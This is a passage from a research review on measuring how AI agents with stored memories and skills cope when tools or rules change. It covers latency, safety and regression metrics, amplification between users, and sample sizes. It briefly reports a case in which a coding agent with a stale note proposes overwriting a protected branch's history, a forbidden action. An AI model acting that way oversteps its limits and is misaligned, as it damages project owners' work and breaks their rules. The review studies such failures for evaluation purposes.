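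The timing of the change also matters. If a price changes after Ben's agent has read it but before Ana's has, only Ben's agent can be out of date. *EnvOS* (2026) waits until the agent has received the original value, then changes it once, at the next request. *ReplayLens* (2026) keeps the agent and its future task the same and alters only the stored history. The comparison that Qian and colleagues want requires controlling both the timing of the change and the differences in stored history.

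### Five measures

Qian and colleagues suggest reporting five numbers for each user.

Adaptation latency, α_L, is the position of the first relevant task after the change that starts an unbroken run of m successes. If m is 3 and the results are fail, pass, fail, pass, pass, pass, the latency is 4, because the pass on task 2 was followed by a failure. If no such run occurs within T tasks, the latency is T + 1 or infinity. Latency is counted in tasks, not days, so a latency of 3 can mean two hours of unreliable results for someone who runs a report hourly and two months for someone who runs it monthly.

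Graceful degradation, γ, is the share of failures in which the agent admits that it can't do the task or is unsure, avoids unsupported claims, and offers a concrete next step.

Safety preservation, σ, compares how often the agent passes safety and privacy checks before and after the change. Researchers should report both rates along with their ratio. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what such checks should catch. A coding agent has an outdated stored note that a project branch is unprotected, and it proposes to overwrite the branch's history, which the project forbids. On 150 coding cases with corrupted stored records, the paper's ordinary agent acted correctly and safely in 38.7%. With a framework that checks and repairs records before the agent acts, the figure was 93.3%.

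Coherence, κ, measures whether tasks that don't depend on the changed part still work. Calculating it requires a dependency graph, a map of which memories and skills rely on which tools and rules. Drawing one by hand is laborious. The benchmark in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) labels which stored facts a piece of new evidence makes wrong, including facts three or more steps away. It also includes facts that should be kept, such as one that loses one source but still has another. An agent that deletes everything remotely connected to a change would wrongly delete these.

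Regression rate, ρ, is the share of a user's previously successful tasks that fail after the change:

ρ = (tasks that passed before and failed after) / (tasks that passed before)

### The statistics tool

To show how the measures work, Qian and colleagues simulate a reporting assistant that calculates correlations. The light user has no stored skills that use the statistics tool. The power user has two, and both call it as `correlation(x, y)`. An update then requires a third argument, `method="pearson"`.

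The simulation compares an agent that never repairs its calls, one that repairs them with moderate probability after an error, and one that notices version tags and repairs both calls and skills with higher probability. Each row of the table comes from 200 runs with six calls to the tool, and three consecutive successes count as recovery.

| Repair | User | α_L | γ | σ | κ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
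| Never | Light | 6 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Never | Power | 6 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| After an error | Light | 3 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0 |
| After an error | Power | 3 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| By version tag | Light | 1 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0 |
| By version tag | Power | 1 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.17 |

When the agent makes repairs after an error, both users have a latency of 3, but the power user has lost half of the tasks that used to work, while the light user has lost none. Measuring only recovery would miss this difference. The agent fixed its direct calls but left many of the old skills broken.

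These figures depend on the assumed repair probabilities and aren't measurements of agents. The light user's regression rate is zero even when the agent repairs nothing, because she has no stored skill to break.

Two entries also don't fit the definitions. An agent that doesn't recover within six calls should have a latency of 7 or infinity, not 6. Coherence is supposed to cover only tasks that don't depend on the changed tool, so it's unclear why it drops to 0.50 for the power user when the agent does nothing. The simulation may have counted the broken skills.

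Qian and colleagues ran a real model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with three user profiles and two events to check that their software could read and score a model's actions. They report no comparison between users. In the one exchange they describe, the model left out the method, received an error message and usually supplied the method on the next call.

The simulated success of version tags looks optimistic compared with the results of Xu and colleagues, who put a version number in every tool description and added an update notice to the request. Success with outdated experience rose only from 46% to 50%. Telling agents to read back the stored result and correct any mismatch raised it to 91%, but they then needed more than twice as many model calls as agents with valid experience. The changes they tested produced no error, but the missing argument in the statistics example does, so tags might work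 somewhat better there.

### Amplification as a difference of differences

None of the five measures directly states whether a change hurts Ben more than Ana. For that, subtract Ana's drop from Ben's:

A = (Ben before − Ben after) − (Ana before − Ana after)

A is positive when the change did more damage to Ben than to the other user. If the two users differ only in stored state, a positive A means Ben's state amplified the damage, and a negative A means his state dampened it.

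Whether a change affects one user more than another can also depend on how one measures the drop. If Ana's success rate falls from 90% to 80% and Ben's from 60% to 50%, both fall by 10 percentage points, but Ben's relative drop is larger (about 17%, compared with 11% for Ana).

| Scale | Ana | Ben | Larger drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| Relative drop | 11% | 17% | Ben |
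| Odds of success fall by a factor of | 2.25 | 1.5 | Ana |

So the same four numbers can be read as amplification, dampening or neither, depending on the scale. Points are usually the sensible choice for someone who has to deal with the failures, but researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

The problem goes away when the change reverses which of the two users does better. In Xu and colleagues' runs with incomplete documentation, agents with experience did better than novices before the change (100% against 63%) and worse after it (23% against 63%). The effect is amplified on all three scales. In points, A is (100 − 23) − (63 − 63) = 77.

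The novices' drop was zero because each change ran in both directions, which makes the averages before and after it the same for agents with no history. Individual changes did affect novices, who always succeeded when the service numbered January as month 1 but only 40% of the time when January was month 0. A switch from 1 to 0 would therefore lower a novice's success rate by 60 percentage points, and the reverse switch offsets this in the average.

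Huang and colleagues report the change in the advantage that agents get from keeping their experience, which is very close to A. At the first affected task, this advantage shrank by about 36 points after changes in how resources are organized, 37 after changes in how tools work, and 40 after changes in what is available. By the fourth affected task, it had almost completely recovered from the changes in how resources are organized, but it was still about 9 points short after the changes to tools.

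The choice of scale does matter here, because without stored experience every model averaged below 26 out of 100 and had few points to lose. Agents with stored experience had larger drops but didn't generally end up worse off. When Gemini 4 Argon kept its experience, it scored 50 on the first tasks affected by a change, about twice its average without any. A power user might reasonably accept bigger setbacks for better service the rest of the time, so a report on amplification should give the success rates as well as the drops.

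### How many runs it takes

A difference of differences combines the random error of four success rates, which makes it expensive to measure. The number of independent runs needed in each of the four cells (two users, before and after) is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Σ p(1 − p) / A²

The sum covers the four success rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

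Suppose that both users start at 90%, and that Ana falls to 80% and Ben to 65%. Their drops are 10 and 25 points, so A is 0.15, and the sum is 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.2275 = 0.5675. This gives:

n = 7.84 × 0.5675 / 0.0225 ≈ 198

The researcher needs about 200 runs per cell, or 800 in total, for one change and two users. Detecting a 15-point drop for one user alone, from 90% to 75%, would take only about 190 runs in total. If Ben's drop were 15 points instead of 25, the researcher would need about 1,650 runs per cell.

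As in Gupta's experiment, repeated runs of the same few tasks aren't fully independent. To allow for this, *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), a study of agents that fix software bugs, calculates its confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks. Giving both users the same tasks also helps, because differences in task difficulty then largely cancel out when comparing them.

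The regression rate doesn't have this advantage, because Qian and colleagues define it over each user's own tasks. If Ben's tasks include many complicated reports and Ana's don't, his higher rate may reflect the reports rather than his stored state.

### Failures that occur without any change

The regression rate, ρ, counts only tasks that passed before the change, and some of these would have failed a second attempt anyway. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, ρ is about 0.10 even without a change.

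For a user whose tasks succeed 60% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.40. If a researcher compared the two users' regression rates, a change would appear to have hurt one user four times as much as the other, even though no change had been made.

The remedy is a no-event control. The researcher restores each user's stored state, runs the tasks again without the event, and calculates ρ from that run. If Ana's rate is 0.25 with the event and 0.10 without it, the event accounts for about 0.15. When all tasks are equally reliable, this difference is a drop of about 15 percentage points in her success rate. If the control and the main test run over the same period, the comparison also removes other influences, such as an update by the model's provider partway through.

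Choosing only tasks the agent solves reliably is a weaker substitute. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) looked for cases in which memory made coding agents fail, starting with 76 tasks that an agent without memory had solved in all three attempts. This removes many unreliable tasks, but a task with a 90% chance of success still has a 10% chance of failing on the fourth attempt after passing three times. Because chance could cause failures, the researchers also read the logs and counted a failure only if memory had visibly shaped the wrong decision. They found 115 such failures across five memory systems. Reading logs gives a better idea of the cause than a failure rate alone, but it takes a lot of work and depends on the reader's judgment.

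### Invented users, private logs and too many combinations

A weakness of the proposal is that testers have to invent the users. Qian and colleagues gave their power user outdated memories, outdated skills and a lax privacy policy, and these choices came close to determining the result. Real power users might keep their skills up to date because they use them so often.

Invented histories can also hide the harm done by outdated experience. Xu and colleagues compared experience that agents had gained themselves with histories that the researchers had written for them. After a change, agents succeeded 46% of the time with their own outdated experience but 88% with a written history in which the agent had read back its result. The agents copied this check along with the outdated call, which let them catch the mistake. Without that step in the written history, success was 58%, so the check had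 hidden most of the harm.

A better approach is to let each agent build up its stored state by doing tasks, as Xu and Huang and their colleagues did, but those tasks are still made up. Checks on simulated users don't show that real users resemble them either. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for personalized phone agents, 96.6% of the simulated user's answers stuck to its profile or the task's hidden details and revealed nothing extra, which shows only that the simulator follows the profile.

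Real logs would be more convincing than invented examples. Peng and colleagues examined 100 sessions between real people and coding agents. A model flagged 60 possible cases in which an agent kept relying on old information despite evidence against it, with some visible consequence, and 40 remained after a check of the cited messages and their order. The pattern evidently occurs in real use, though Peng and colleagues call these cases candidates rather than proven. They also don't show how often the problem occurs among users in general or among people who use agents for travel or shopping.

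Logs of personal agents are much harder to share than coding sessions. Ana's would contain her passport details, her payments and messages from people who never agreed to take part. Qian and colleagues suggest checking invented profiles against logs from users who consent, although these users may not be typical. Removing names and account numbers protects the volunteers but can break the skills and tool settings that the test needs. One compromise is to combine real events with artificial users. The 105 software releases in *Repo2Skill-Evo* come from public projects and expose nobody's private data. Researchers could also ask companies for summary figures, such as how many skills users store and how old those skills are, and build profiles to match.

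The number of combinations is a more practical obstacle. If each of the five kinds of stored state can be either current or outdated, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible users. With 200 runs per user before any change and 200 after each of ten change events, a full test takes 32 × 11 × 200, or about 70,000 runs. Changing one kind of state at a time takes only six users and about 13,000 runs, which is within reach with simulated tools, given that Xu and colleagues ran more than 12,000 trials.

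But some failures require two conditions together. In the reimbursement example, the outdated skill could damage the reports only because the agent also had permission to change them. A test that varied skills and permissions separately could miss this. Qian and colleagues accept that nobody can test everything, and recommend concentrating on the riskiest links, such as those between memories and tools and between skills and safety rules. Testers still have to decide in advance which links are risky, and they would miss failures involving links they hadn't considered.
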